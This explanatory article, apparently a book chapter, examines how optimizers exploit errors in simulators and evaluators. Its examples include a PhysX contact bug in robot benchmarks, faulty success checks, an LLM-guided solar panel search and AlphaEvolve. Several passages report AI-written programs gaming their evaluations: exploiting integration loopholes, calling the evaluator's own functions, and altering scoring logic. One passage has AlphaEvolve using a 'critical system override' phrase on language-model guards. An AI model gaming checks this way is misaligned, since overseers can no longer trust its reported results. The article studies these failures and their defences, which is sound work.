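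More training data doesn't always make a learned simulator harder to exploit. Chemists use learned simulators to calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) describes using them to search for low-energy shapes of molecules. The search only rotated parts of a molecule around its bonds, so it shouldn't have changed which atoms were bonded. But it found false low-energy structures with all the learned models, including some where a hydrogen atom had more than one bond. The problem was worse in models trained on extra data for the specific molecule. The same search found no such structures with GFN2-xTB, an approximate quantum method with hand-written equations.

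Hand-written equations can fail, as Punch's collapsed carbon atoms showed, and a learned model can fail in a very similar way. In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026), a search for stable structures often left a few lead atoms 1.3 to 1.7 ångströms apart, less than half their normal distance. The researchers attribute this to a "hole" in the learned energy, which was so small that their simulations of lead at different temperatures never reached it.

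### The gap in cars and city layouts

Engineers have measured similar gaps in simulations of fluid flow. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), researchers used several optimization methods to change the shapes of cars until a learned simulator predicted 30 per cent less drag. They then checked 20 cars from each method in OpenFOAM, a conventional fluid solver. For four of the methods, OpenFOAM calculated an average reduction of only about 17 to 21 per cent.

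Part of this gap arose because the learned simulator predicted only the drag from air pressure, while OpenFOAM also included friction along the surface, and this part isn't exploitation. If pressure causes about 85 per cent of a car's drag, which is plausible, cutting pressure drag by 30 per cent would reduce the total by about 25 per cent. That leaves 4 to 8 percentage points of the gap to explain. OpenFOAM is also a simulator, so the gap between the learned simulator and a wind-tunnel test of a real car could be larger or smaller.

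The size of the gap depends a lot on the network. *Pretrained Video Models as Differentiable Physics Simulators for Urban Wind Flows* (2026) compares two networks that guided the design of city layouts with comfortable wind conditions, with a conventional solver run at every step of the optimization as a check. With OFormer, the predicted discomfort kept falling in later steps while the solver's value levelled off or rose. With WinDiNet, the researchers' own network, the two values stayed close in all five experiments, although its predicted discomfort was always slightly too low. If running the solver at every step takes too much computation, an engineer could run it occasionally and stop the optimization when the two values begin to separate.

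Another defence is to keep the optimizer away from designs for which the network's confidence is low. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) does this for aircraft wings by setting a minimum for the confidence that the network outputs with each prediction. Without that minimum, the optimizer exploited the network and ended up with wing shapes for which the confidence was nearly zero. This defence works only if low confidence coincides with large errors, which it didn't in the small robot network.

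Learned simulators can work better for testing existing policies than for searching for new ones. In *PlayWorld* (2026), predicted success rates for a range of robot policies correlated at 0.88 with the rates on real robots. However, *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models tended to show a robot completing the task after a failed grasp, which overstated the success rates of the worst policies most. Its new model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator.

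### How far ahead a learned simulator can be trusted

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or either the simulator or the environment gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions.

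This sounds worse than it is, because it counts even tiny disagreements. The paper therefore also asks when a simulator can be safe from disagreements larger than some tolerance ε. If a policy earns at most 1 point per step, the longest safe horizon, roughly the number of steps that a policy plans ahead, is

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

δ is the largest share of probability the simulator ever puts on the wrong next state. If δ is 1 per cent and the tolerance is 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times as accurate extends the horizon to only 101 steps.

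Take Cover lasts up to 2,100 steps and gives 1 point per step. δ would have to be below about 1 in 19,000 to rule out ranking errors of more than 210 points, a tenth of the maximum. A network that can't track the number of monsters surely has a much larger δ. But the formula covers the worst case, and the controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did well without that guarantee.

Planning only a short way ahead also seems to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that plans a few steps ahead in a learned simulator, acts, and plans again from what actually happened. When the task was to swing up a two-part pendulum, its predicted and actual scores differed little. The researchers think this is probably because the short horizon and constant replanning give simulator errors little time to grow before the next real observation corrects them.

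## False contacts in robot benchmarks, traced to their cause

Unlike the learned version of Doom, a conventional physics engine may have a faulty line of code that can be fixed. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a badly scaled constant in PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, was making simulated robots fail tasks they had done correctly.

Zhou and colleagues were auditing benchmarks, the standard sets of simulated tasks that researchers use to compare robot policies. A policy attempts each task from many starting positions, a script checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the success rate is the policy's score. Most of the audit used RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. The main policy was LingBot-VA, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements. Zhou and colleagues also tested HyVLA, which chooses movements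 from camera images and a written instruction, on 11 of the tasks.

The error mostly harmed these policies. They were not searching for it, and nothing in the tests rewarded them for using it. RoboTwin's scripted demonstration, a fixed program that is given every object's position, ran into it too. The benchmark runs this program first and skips any starting position where it fails. On the task of putting a can in a basket, the program failed from 22 starting positions, and in 16 of those attempts the simulator threw an object.

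### A can thrown out of a basket

In one attempt, LingBot-VA put the can in the basket and let go. The can was drifting at 0.2 metres per second. Within one 4-millisecond time step, its speed jumped to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The 10-gram can had gained 2.4 joules of false energy. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

Zhou and colleagues recorded 99 of these ejections on the can task. When an ejection began, the engine typically reported that the can was 21.5 millimetres inside the basket wall. The can moved less than a millimetre in that step, so it couldn't have got that deep. In the 35 attempts they traced, the parts that supposedly overlapped were typically 15 millimetres apart.

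PhysX tries to remove an overlap within a single step. For 21.5 millimetres, this requires a speed of

0.0215 m / 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 m/s

The measured change in the can's velocity was 4.36 metres per second, which is close to this and enough to throw the can almost a metre into the air.

Halving the time step, normally a good test for numerical error, would make this ejection worse. If the engine still removed the whole overlap in one step, it would have to push the objects apart at almost 11 metres per second. Cheney's soft robots gained false energy from long time steps, but here a shorter step adds more. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that overlapping objects may "explode" for this reason, and that the same can happen when a user drastically shortens the time step mid-simulation.

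### A threshold that didn't account for size

The guide explains why a real overlap can throw objects apart. It doesn't explain why PhysX reported an overlap between objects that weren't touching.

The engine represents the can as 22 convex pieces and the basket as 54, and checks pairs of pieces for contact. It finds the gap between two pieces with GJK, an algorithm from 1988. The gap is the smallest difference between a point on one piece and a point on the other. GJK searches for it using a simple figure, such as a line segment or a triangle, and improves the figure in each round.

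Rounding errors make an extremely thin triangle unreliable, so it is sensible to reject one. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

The quantity between the bars is twice the triangle's area. The threshold, about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, is the relative precision of 32-bit numbers, but the code compares it with the square of that quantity, calculated from lengths in metres. For a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres, the square is 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so the engine rejects the triangle although nothing is wrong with its shape. If the program measured lengths in centimetres, the value would be 100 million times as large and the triangle would easily pass.

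After rejecting the triangle, the algorithm falls back to a line segment and stops getting closer to the answer. It then exits through a branch that returns the wrong points and skips the check on whether the pieces are close enough to touch. These points lead the next routine to choose a face on the far side of a piece. The routine then reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap, so a gap of 10 millimetres beside a piece 12 millimetres thick becomes an overlap of 22 millimetres.

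PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects the same kind of right triangle only when its sides are shorter than about a third of a millimetre. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. The old version reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. Changing only the threshold removed all 20 and left the depth of four real contacts unchanged. When they made the same change inside the simulator, the number of the scripted demonstration's attempts at the can task that had ejections fell from 18 of 60 to 1.

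This evidence about the cause is unusually strong because it doesn't depend on how any policy behaved. The symptom was already known. *PhysX Best Practices*, a page in the manual for the game engine O3DE, warns that objects intersecting the terrain might "rocket into space" and suggests switching off a PhysX feature called the persistent contact manifold. In RoboTwin, switching it off makes PhysX use a different contact routine, which cut LingBot-VA's attempts with an ejection from 12 in 100 to 3. A user could have found this workaround without learning that some of the overlaps were false.

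### How engines remove an overlap

The false contact does so much damage because of the contact response that follows it. To study that response alone, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in and around the basket wall, without a robot. Nearly all of these positions had a real overlap of at least 5 millimetres. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres.

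| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91 per cent | 8.77 |
| PhysX, can ten times as heavy | 90 per cent | 6.86 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90 per cent | 16.78 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65 per cent | 1.36 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0 | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 milliseconds | 5 per cent | 0.56 |
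| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 milliseconds | 42 per cent | 1.99 |

Here, increasing the number of solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed, because the solver removed the overlap faster. Engineers usually expect the extra computation per step to improve accuracy.

MuJoCo did much better with its soft contacts, but it threw cans too when the time constant was shorter. Its contact detection can also be wrong. In a different benchmark, it reported that a mug was 243 millimetres inside part of a microwave, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug left the gripper at only 1.57 metres per second. A slow contact response limits the harm from a false contact even when the reported overlap is very large.

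Nvidia recommends limiting the separation speed, but this isn't a good patch for the whole benchmark. With a limit of 1 metre per second throughout each attempt, LingBot-VA succeeded at placing various objects in a basket in 10 of 20 attempts, down from 18. The limit applies to every contact, including those between the fingers and the object, so it may have interfered with the grasp.

### Replaying an attempt exactly

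A video can easily miss the cause of an ejection. At 30 frames per second, the camera records one frame about every eight physics steps, so the can is in the basket in one frame and flying in the next. The success check records only that the can ended up outside. An engineer relying on either the video or the check could reasonably conclude that the robot had dropped the can badly.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step. It looks for an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds and then changes velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step, an acceleration about nine times that of gravity. The object must also reach 0.5 metres per second and travel at least 4 centimetres. SimuGuard then removes events with an ordinary explanation. A falling object counts only if its speed is more than 1.5 times what the fall could produce,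 so after a fall of 10 centimetres it must exceed about 2.1 metres per second. A similar rule removes objects that the robot is pushing along inside a container.

Five robotics engineers judged that 37 of 40 clips of detected events on the can task were physically implausible. They found nothing implausible in 20 other clips chosen to be difficult.

To find out whether an ejection decided the result, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene with one setting changed and repeats the recorded motor commands from the first step. Running the policy again wouldn't answer this, because LingBot-VA can succeed in one run and fail in another from the same starting position, as it did from 15 of 37 positions on the can task. The replay can't start from a saved state partway through, because PhysX doesn't restore its stored contact information exactly and objects soon end up millimetres or centimetres out of place.

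The replay matches the recording in every digit if SimuGuard also restores some less obvious values. On the LIBERO benchmark, which uses MuJoCo, all 400 replays matched when the tool restored the solver's starting guess at each step, and none of 33 matched when it didn't. All 110 replays also matched on RoboLab, which runs PhysX on a graphics processor, even though *GPUSimBench* (2026) warns that running calculations in parallel on such processors introduces small numerical variations.

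The tool changes the setting 0.1 seconds before the first ejection, so everything before the change stays identical. On the can task, limiting the separation speed turned 18 of 21 failures with an ejection into successes. Making the can ten times as heavy turned 14 of the 21 into successes, even though weight wasn't the cause. A benchmark designer who tried only the heavier can might have decided that the original was too light and left the threshold unchanged.

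### What the error did to the scores

Ejections were concentrated in five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, such as baskets and bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an ejection. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained one.

With the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at the five tasks, compared with 89 in the original engine. Attempts with an ejection fell from 12 to none. On 39 other tasks, its score hardly changed, from 721 to 719 successes in 780 attempts.

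LingBot-VA's improvement from 89 to 98 is less certain than the disappearance of the ejections. Of the 83 starting positions scored in both engines, it succeeded on 8 only in the repaired engine and on 2 only in the original. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. HyVLA's larger sample provides stronger evidence. Its successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300, and its attempts with an ejection fell from 40 to 1.

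Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successes on the five tasks included an ejection. Sixteen of these were on the can task, where the can sometimes fell back into the basket. But LingBot-VA succeeded in only 43 per cent of attempts at that task with an ejection, and in 96 per cent of those without, so an optimizer training a policy in this engine would probably favour movements that avoid ejections, such as keeping the can away from the wall. That habit would be useless on a real robot, but it wouldn't exploit the error. The same error would have raised the score if the task had been to get the can out of the basket.

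Zhou and colleagues also replayed every attempt that had an ejection, briefly limiting the ejected object's separation speed. For LingBot-VA, 21 of the 40 failures became successes, but 10 of the 19 successes became failures. Its score on the five tasks rose from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent. HyVLA's total rose only from 90 to 91 per cent, and its score on the can task fell from 80 to 75 per cent.

The error may have caused some of the ten lost successes, but we can't tell from the replays how many. LingBot-VA chose its later movements after seeing where the can had landed. The replay repeats those movements even though the can is now somewhere else, so the robot may miss it. The limit seems harmless when brief, since it changed none of the results in 133 attempts without an ejection. But when Zhou and colleagues replayed old movements in the repaired engine, 27 of 197 successes without a detected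 ejection also failed, because small differences in the grasp changed what happened later. New attempts in the repaired engine measure a policy's skill better, because the policy can react to what it sees.

### The comparison with real robots

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five models on real demonstrations and tested each one 30 times on a real two-armed robot. The three tasks were stacking bowls, stacking blocks and placing objects in a basket.

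| Model | Original engine, of 100 | Repaired engine, of 100 | Real robot, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

HyVLA ranked first in the original engine but fourth on the robot. In the repaired engine, the ranking matches the robot's except for a tie for first place. The rank correlation with the robot rises from 0.40 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

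This match is weaker than it looks. Counting HyVLA's 200 extra attempts brings its success rate in the repaired engine to 96.7 per cent, which puts it ahead of LingBot-VLA and breaks the match. The correlation is then about 0.87, still much higher than 0.40. The top four models are also within four successes of one another on the real robot, so their true order is uncertain.

In a comparison of eight models on RoboDojo, another benchmark that uses PhysX, removing the attempts with ejections left the models in the same order, and the correlation with real success rates stayed at 0.81. Ejections therefore can't explain why the simulated and real rankings differ on RoboDojo.

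### How common the errors are

SimuGuard flagged about 4 per cent of LingBot-VA's attempts across all of RoboTwin. On RoboLab and RoboDojo it flagged about 15 per cent, but a person who checked samples judged fewer than a third of those flags to be real errors, which leaves about 4 per cent. The two benchmarks based on MuJoCo had fewer, with 2 of 400 attempts on LIBERO and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa. The policies and tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the engines.

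Removing these attempts raised LingBot-VA's score across all 50 RoboTwin tasks from 90.8 to 93.0 per cent, while the scores of two weaker policies on RoboLab rose by less than half a percentage point. A weak policy would have failed most of the affected attempts anyway. As policies make fewer mistakes of their own, simulator errors can account for a growing share of their failures.

Upgrading PhysX won't remove all the errors. It uses different contact code on graphics processors, and that code also reported false overlaps at thin walls. Zhou and colleagues haven't found the cause yet. Real overlaps can still throw objects. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one, sank 32 millimetres into it, and sent it off at 63 metres per second. The smaller threshold made no difference.

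On RoboLab, objects sometimes stuck to a gripper after it opened. In one attempt, a plate rose 10 centimetres while touching only one finger of the open gripper. In another, a drill hung from a finger beyond the edge of the table. The ejection detector can miss this because the object may not accelerate suddenly. Zhou and colleagues added a rule that flags an attempt if an object is touching only the fingers half a second after the gripper opens and then moves at least 10 centimetres with them. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 attempts. They checked 20 by eye and found that in 10, the object was sticking to the gripper or passing through it.

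Only 5 of the 179 flagged attempts succeeded, which makes sense when a task requires the robot to put something down. An optimizer could still benefit from the error in a task that rewards lifting or carrying, since the robot wouldn't need a proper grasp. Zhou and colleagues haven't fixed the error.

### Errors in the success check

Even with perfect physics, a benchmark can give the wrong score if its success check is wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the instructions for 142 tasks in RoboTwin, RoboCasa and RoboDojo with the code that checks for success. The model proposed situations where the two might conflict and set them up in the simulator. A second model then judged the images without seeing the code.

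Of the 61 faults found, 40 gave credit for unfinished tasks and 21 rejected correct work. Many of RoboTwin's checks read the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. In one task, the robot had to put a computer mouse on a stand. The check accepted the attempt as soon as the program sent the command to open the gripper, while the fingers still held the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand.

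Some of these faults raised policies' success rates without any deliberate exploitation. On a bell-clicking task, the success rate of the policy X-VLA fell from 95 to 20 per cent when the check required the gripper to touch the bell. These faults are objective loopholes, and an optimizer could easily learn to exploit them, because stopping above the bell is simpler than pressing it. *Faster and Better?* (2026) lists an even easier one in RoboCasa, where the start and destination in a task to move drinkware between counters could be the same counter, so the task counted as complete before the robot moved.

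SimuGuard uses each benchmark's own success check, so it can't find these faults. An earlier audit, *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), looked for other problems, including tasks that policies can solve with shortcuts and improvements too small to be statistically significant. Removing attempts with ejections raised LingBot-VA's RoboTwin score by 2.2 percentage points, while repairing the success checks lowered it by 3.1 points in a separate set of attempts. Errors like these can offset each other, so a benchmark's total can be roughly right even when it scores many individual attempts wrongly.

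## Solar panel structures designed by a language-model search in 2026

A search for better solar panels at Google Research kept whatever raised the simulated energy, and its first winning designs violated the laws of physics. In RoboTwin, by contrast, no optimizer was searching for the false contacts, and they mostly lowered the robots' scores.

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), Brenner, Dorfman and Platt wanted to improve on flat rooftop panels, which waste much of the morning and evening sun. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, the sun is about 20 degrees above the horizon, and a horizontal panel catches only 34 per cent as much direct light as one facing the sun. In 2012 Bernardi and colleagues had shown that panels arranged in three dimensions can collect several times as much energy from the same area of roof. One of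 their designs was a cube with no top.

Brenner and colleagues gave the 2012 paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent. It found the original simulation code online, got it running and reproduced the main results. It also found several small errors in the code, which they corrected. They then ran a search system called ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), in which a language model receives a program that generates a structure, along with its score, and writes a modified version. The versions form a tree, and the search continues from the promising ones. Each program outputs nine coordinates for each triangular panel, three per corner, and a simulator calculates how much energy the structure would produce in a day.

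### How the simulator calculates a day's energy

The simulator divides each panel into sub-cells and covers one day, 21 June 2011 in Boston, in steps of six minutes. At each step it works out the direction of the sun and traces a ray toward it from the centre of every sub-cell. If the ray hits another panel, the sub-cell is in shadow. A panel in full sun produces a power of

P = I · cos θ · T(θ) · A · η

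Here I is the strength of the sunlight, θ is the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel, and A is the panel's area. T is the share of the light that gets through the transparent cover, and η is the cells' efficiency, which is 12 per cent. The simulator also follows reflected light for one bounce in case it hits another panel. To calculate the daily energy, it averages the power at the start and end of each six-minute interval, multiplies by the length of the interval, and adds up the results.

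These formulas give about 100 watts per square metre for a horizontal panel at noon. Brenner and colleagues describe a base 20 metres wide, which would produce about 40 kilowatts, but they report a peak power of 122.7 milliwatts for the flat panel, which fits a base 3.5 centimetres wide. The mismatch shouldn't affect comparisons between designs, because under these formulas a structure collects the same energy per square metre of base at any size.

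### Panels that hung in the air

The first search found designs about four times as efficient as the flat panel. In the best design, panels hung unsupported about 10 metres up, and slanting light passed underneath.

The simulator calculates only light, so it has no weight and no supports. Levitation is therefore a case of missing physics.

Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a check that uses breadth-first search to find triangles that aren't connected to the ground. The search starts with the triangles that touch the ground, then repeatedly adds every triangle that shares a corner with one already found, until there are no more to add. If any triangles are left over, the design gets a large penalty. The check also converts the coordinates to whole numbers so that it can treat two corners as the same point even if rounding has made them differ slightly.

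This check blocks floating panels but doesn't test whether a structure could stand up. A heavy roof that touches a wall at a single corner would pass. The check could also reject a sound design because one panel's edge rests on the middle of another and the two don't share a corner.

Levitation also can't fully explain a factor of four, if that figure refers to the daily energy from the same base. However the panels are arranged, they can't collect more sunlight than enters the box around them. For a cube of width s, the power of the light that enters is

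I · s² · (|dₓ| + |dᵧ| + |d_z|)

where dₓ, dᵧ and d_z are the east–west, north–south and vertical components of an arrow of length 1 that points at the sun. A flat panel on the floor gets only the vertical part. Adding this up over the day with the simulator's own formula for sunlight, and assuming that no light is lost to reflection, gives a limit of about 2,600 milliwatt-hours, or 2.6 times the flat panel's yield. For a box half as high, the limit is about 1.9 times.

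A design that really beat the flat panel by a factor of four must have reached outside the box or counted some light more than once. Brenner and colleagues mention designs that extended beyond the box to avoid shadows, and their evaluator scores any design with a corner outside it as zero. They don't mention a limit on the total energy. Such a limit takes a few lines of code and would have flagged the levitating design without anyone looking at a picture.

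### Slivers that cast no shadow

With the connectivity check in place, the search again found high-scoring designs, which contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. According to Brenner and colleagues, the gaps between panels were so small that the simulator's floating-point test failed to register a solid surface. Rays passed through the material without producing a shadow, so several panels could collect the same sunlight. This is a numerical artifact, since the equations for light don't allow it.

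The paper doesn't identify the faulty line of code, but two common features of ray tracers could produce this result. One is that ray tracers often ignore hits closer than a minimum distance, because rounding can make a ray that starts on a panel seem to hit that same panel. If the minimum is 0.1 millimetres and ten panels are stacked within that distance, a ray that starts on any of them ignores the panels above it, and the simulated stack produces ten times as much energy as one panel.

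The other is that the simulator traces only one ray for each sub-cell, from its centre. If a sub-cell is 5 millimetres wide, a sliver half a millimetre wide can lie above it without blocking that ray. The simulator then counts the light on the sliver as well as all the light on the sub-cell below. If the sliver is 0.1 millimetres above the panel, its shadow moves only about half a millimetre while the sun is more than 20 degrees above the horizon.

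An engineer could check for the first error by simulating the same structure at ten times the size. The energy should be exactly 100 times as large, and if it isn't, the design probably depends on a fixed distance in the code. The engineer could expose the second error by tracing many rays from random points on each panel.

Brenner and colleagues mention their repair only in the conclusion, as "overlap penalties". They don't give a formula or the smallest gap that avoids the penalty, so a reader can't tell whether slightly wider gaps still let light through. A penalty on overlaps would also leave the fault in the ray tracer.

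### The designs after the repairs

The researchers then ran searches with different limits on the total panel area. The last column of the table compares each yield with the limit of about 2,600 milliwatt-hours for a cube.

| Structure | Panel area compared with the flat panel | Daily energy (milliwatt-hours) | Multiple of the flat panel | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 | 39 per cent |
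| Tilted sawtooth | up to 3 | 1,837.8 | 1.82 | 70 per cent |
| High table | up to 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 | 77 per cent |
| Open cube (human design) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 | 86 per cent |
| South-facing cavity with a divider | up to 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 | 89 per cent |
| Tilted waffle | up to 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 | 88 per cent |

The best design is a cavity that opens to the south, with a wall down the middle to catch the low sun in the morning and evening. It collects 2.9 per cent more energy than the open cube with the same panel area. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier factor of four, which used the flat panel as its baseline and came from a search with different constraints. The final design collects 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel.

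The gain over the open cube was 2.9 per cent, and even a perfect structure in the same cube could gain only about 16 per cent. The high table, which has east and west walls and a roof, may be more useful in practice because it collects 89 per cent as much energy as the open cube with 40 per cent less panel area. The flat panel still collects the most energy per square metre of panel, so these structures make sense only where roof space is scarcer than money.

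The waffle, a dense grid of walls, scored slightly lower than the cavity despite its much larger area limit. Brenner and colleagues suggest that this points to a physical ceiling caused by panels shading each other. But the cavity also satisfies the larger limit, so the search that produced the waffle missed a better design. The result is still weak evidence that the repair worked, because a search with this much area would probably have scored higher if stacked panels could still collect the same light twice.

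The open cube's reported yield of 2,265.3 milliwatt-hours is too high for the single-sided panels that Brenner and colleagues describe. By the same formulas, five single-sided faces of a cube could produce at most about 1,900 milliwatt-hours, whichever way the walls faced. A rough calculation with cells on both sides of the walls comes close to the reported yield. The comparison between designs may still be fair if the simulator treats them all this way, but a builder would then need more cells than the stated area suggests.

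The paper reports no physical build of any final design. The simulation also covers only one midsummer day, and the waffle's 19-degree tilt matches the position of the noon sun that day. It omits diffuse light from the sky and the electrical losses when some cells in a chain are in shadow. Any of these could easily outweigh a 2.9 per cent difference.

### Inspection and repair by an AI agent

The researchers describe their workflow as a loop in which ERA proposes structures and the simulator scores them. Antigravity and a human expert then look for results that violate the laws of physics. Antigravity writes a patch for the simulator or the score, and the search starts again.

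An agent that can write a new check quickly makes repeated repair much more practical. The physicists who worked with Punch, by contrast, ended the collaboration when the search violated a second physical law. The connectivity check was a sensible response to the levitating panels.

It is harder to know when to stop looking for errors. Floating panels and stacks of slivers are easy to spot when someone inspects the structure, but an error that adds 3 per cent to the yield of an ordinary-looking cavity would be much harder to see, and it could account for the whole improvement over the open cube. Brenner and colleagues don't report how often their inspection missed a known error, or whether they recalculated the final designs with a different ray tracer. Either would make the result more convincing.

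Another system, Vesper, inspects designs earlier. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper excludes flagged candidates from the pool of parents, so they can't pass their exploits on to later generations. This is an advantage over inspecting only the winners, though exploits that the agent misses can still spread.

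Some evidence suggests that agents miss exploits. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. An AI critic checked each setup for known weaknesses before the search began. It caught common ones, but exploits still often appeared during the searches. In one case, a program created a new type of list and redefined its length. One participant said that when they thought a search was doing well, it was often "cheating".

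### Numerical errors in mathematical searches

AlphaEvolve has exploited numerical approximations several times in its work on mathematical problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports on 67 problems tried with the system and describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited loopholes in the setup. One source of loopholes was a verifier that tested a condition at a limited number of points when the condition had to hold everywhere.

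The clearest example comes from the first problem, which was to find a function f that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. For each shift t between 0 and 1, the overlap is the integral of f(x) · f(x + t). The score is the smallest of these overlaps divided by the square of the integral of f. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the system always ended up finding a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

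As a simplified example, suppose the evaluator samples functions at points 0.001 apart, and the shifts it tests all fall halfway between these points. Take a function on an interval of length 2 that equals 1 at every sample point and 1,000 everywhere else. When the evaluator integrates the function, it uses only the sampled 1s, so it gets 2 instead of almost 2,000. When it calculates an overlap, it multiplies each 1 by a shifted value of 1,000. The resulting score is about 250, whereas a function that equals 1 everywhere on the interval has a true score of 0.25.

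Here, the proven limit made the error obvious, as the energy limit could have done for the levitating panels. The irregular shape alone would have been a poor warning sign, because on a related problem AlphaEvolve produced an equally irregular function, made of 50,000 flat steps, that was a genuine improvement. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the first problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. An evaluator can integrate these exactly, which leaves no gaps between sample points to exploit.

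They prevented other exploits by changing the score or the search space. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Putting four corners almost on top of each other is an easy way to cheat, because their distances from any faraway corner become nearly equal. They therefore divided the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If the corners are a millionth of the polygon's width apart, this multiplies the error by a trillion. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

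In another problem, the search had to arrange infinitely long cylinders so that each touched all the others. To stop it from exploiting rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders, the researchers required all contacts to occur inside a cube 100 units wide. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, they used a fast verifier with floating-point numbers, which could let errors through, and a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions.

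A search that exploits errors can still produce good results if the final check is strong enough, and mathematicians have an advantage over engineers here because they can often prove that a result is correct. Researchers also asked AlphaEvolve for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of calculations, so they wrote a more careful check, which proved that the solid's volume is at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

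An inaccurate simulator can also make a correct solution look bad. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle about three guards and a prize of up to $110, with cheap language models playing the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always win $110 from guards who followed the rules. But the models often misunderstood the questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. AlphaEvolve then tried different wordings and finally told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth. This earned the full $110, although it would not work on guards who followed the puzzle's rules.

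### Programs that interfere with their own evaluation

The creatures that Sims evolved could affect their scores only by moving, but a language model that writes programs can also produce code that interferes with the evaluation. A better numerical method therefore isn't always enough to prevent exploits.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that in a cloud scheduling task called CloudCast, some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the running software for the evaluator's own functions so that they could test many answers and return the best one. Legitimate programs reached about 0.01, while these exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff is a reasonable quick fix, but it would also discard any legitimate program that scored above it and keep any exploit that scored below it.

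Sometimes the evaluator omits a basic check. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs chose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator never checked that the number of parts kept matched the budget, and the search exploited this. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and tested them again.

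A stronger defence is to keep the important parts of the evaluation out of the program's control. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a language model, where some programs raised their scores by changing core scientific logic. The evaluator now replaces the program's formula for measuring prediction error with its own, and sets the training data, the test data and the length of the test sequences. With these protections, the best evolved program reached the target in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record.

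## Simulated designs that were then built and tested

Brenner and colleagues do not report building their solar panel structures, but other researchers have built and tested designs found by searching in simulation, and some worked very well.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across, that had to communicate with a dish on the ground. A contractor designed an antenna for them by hand while Lohn, Linden and colleagues evolved another, described in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2003).

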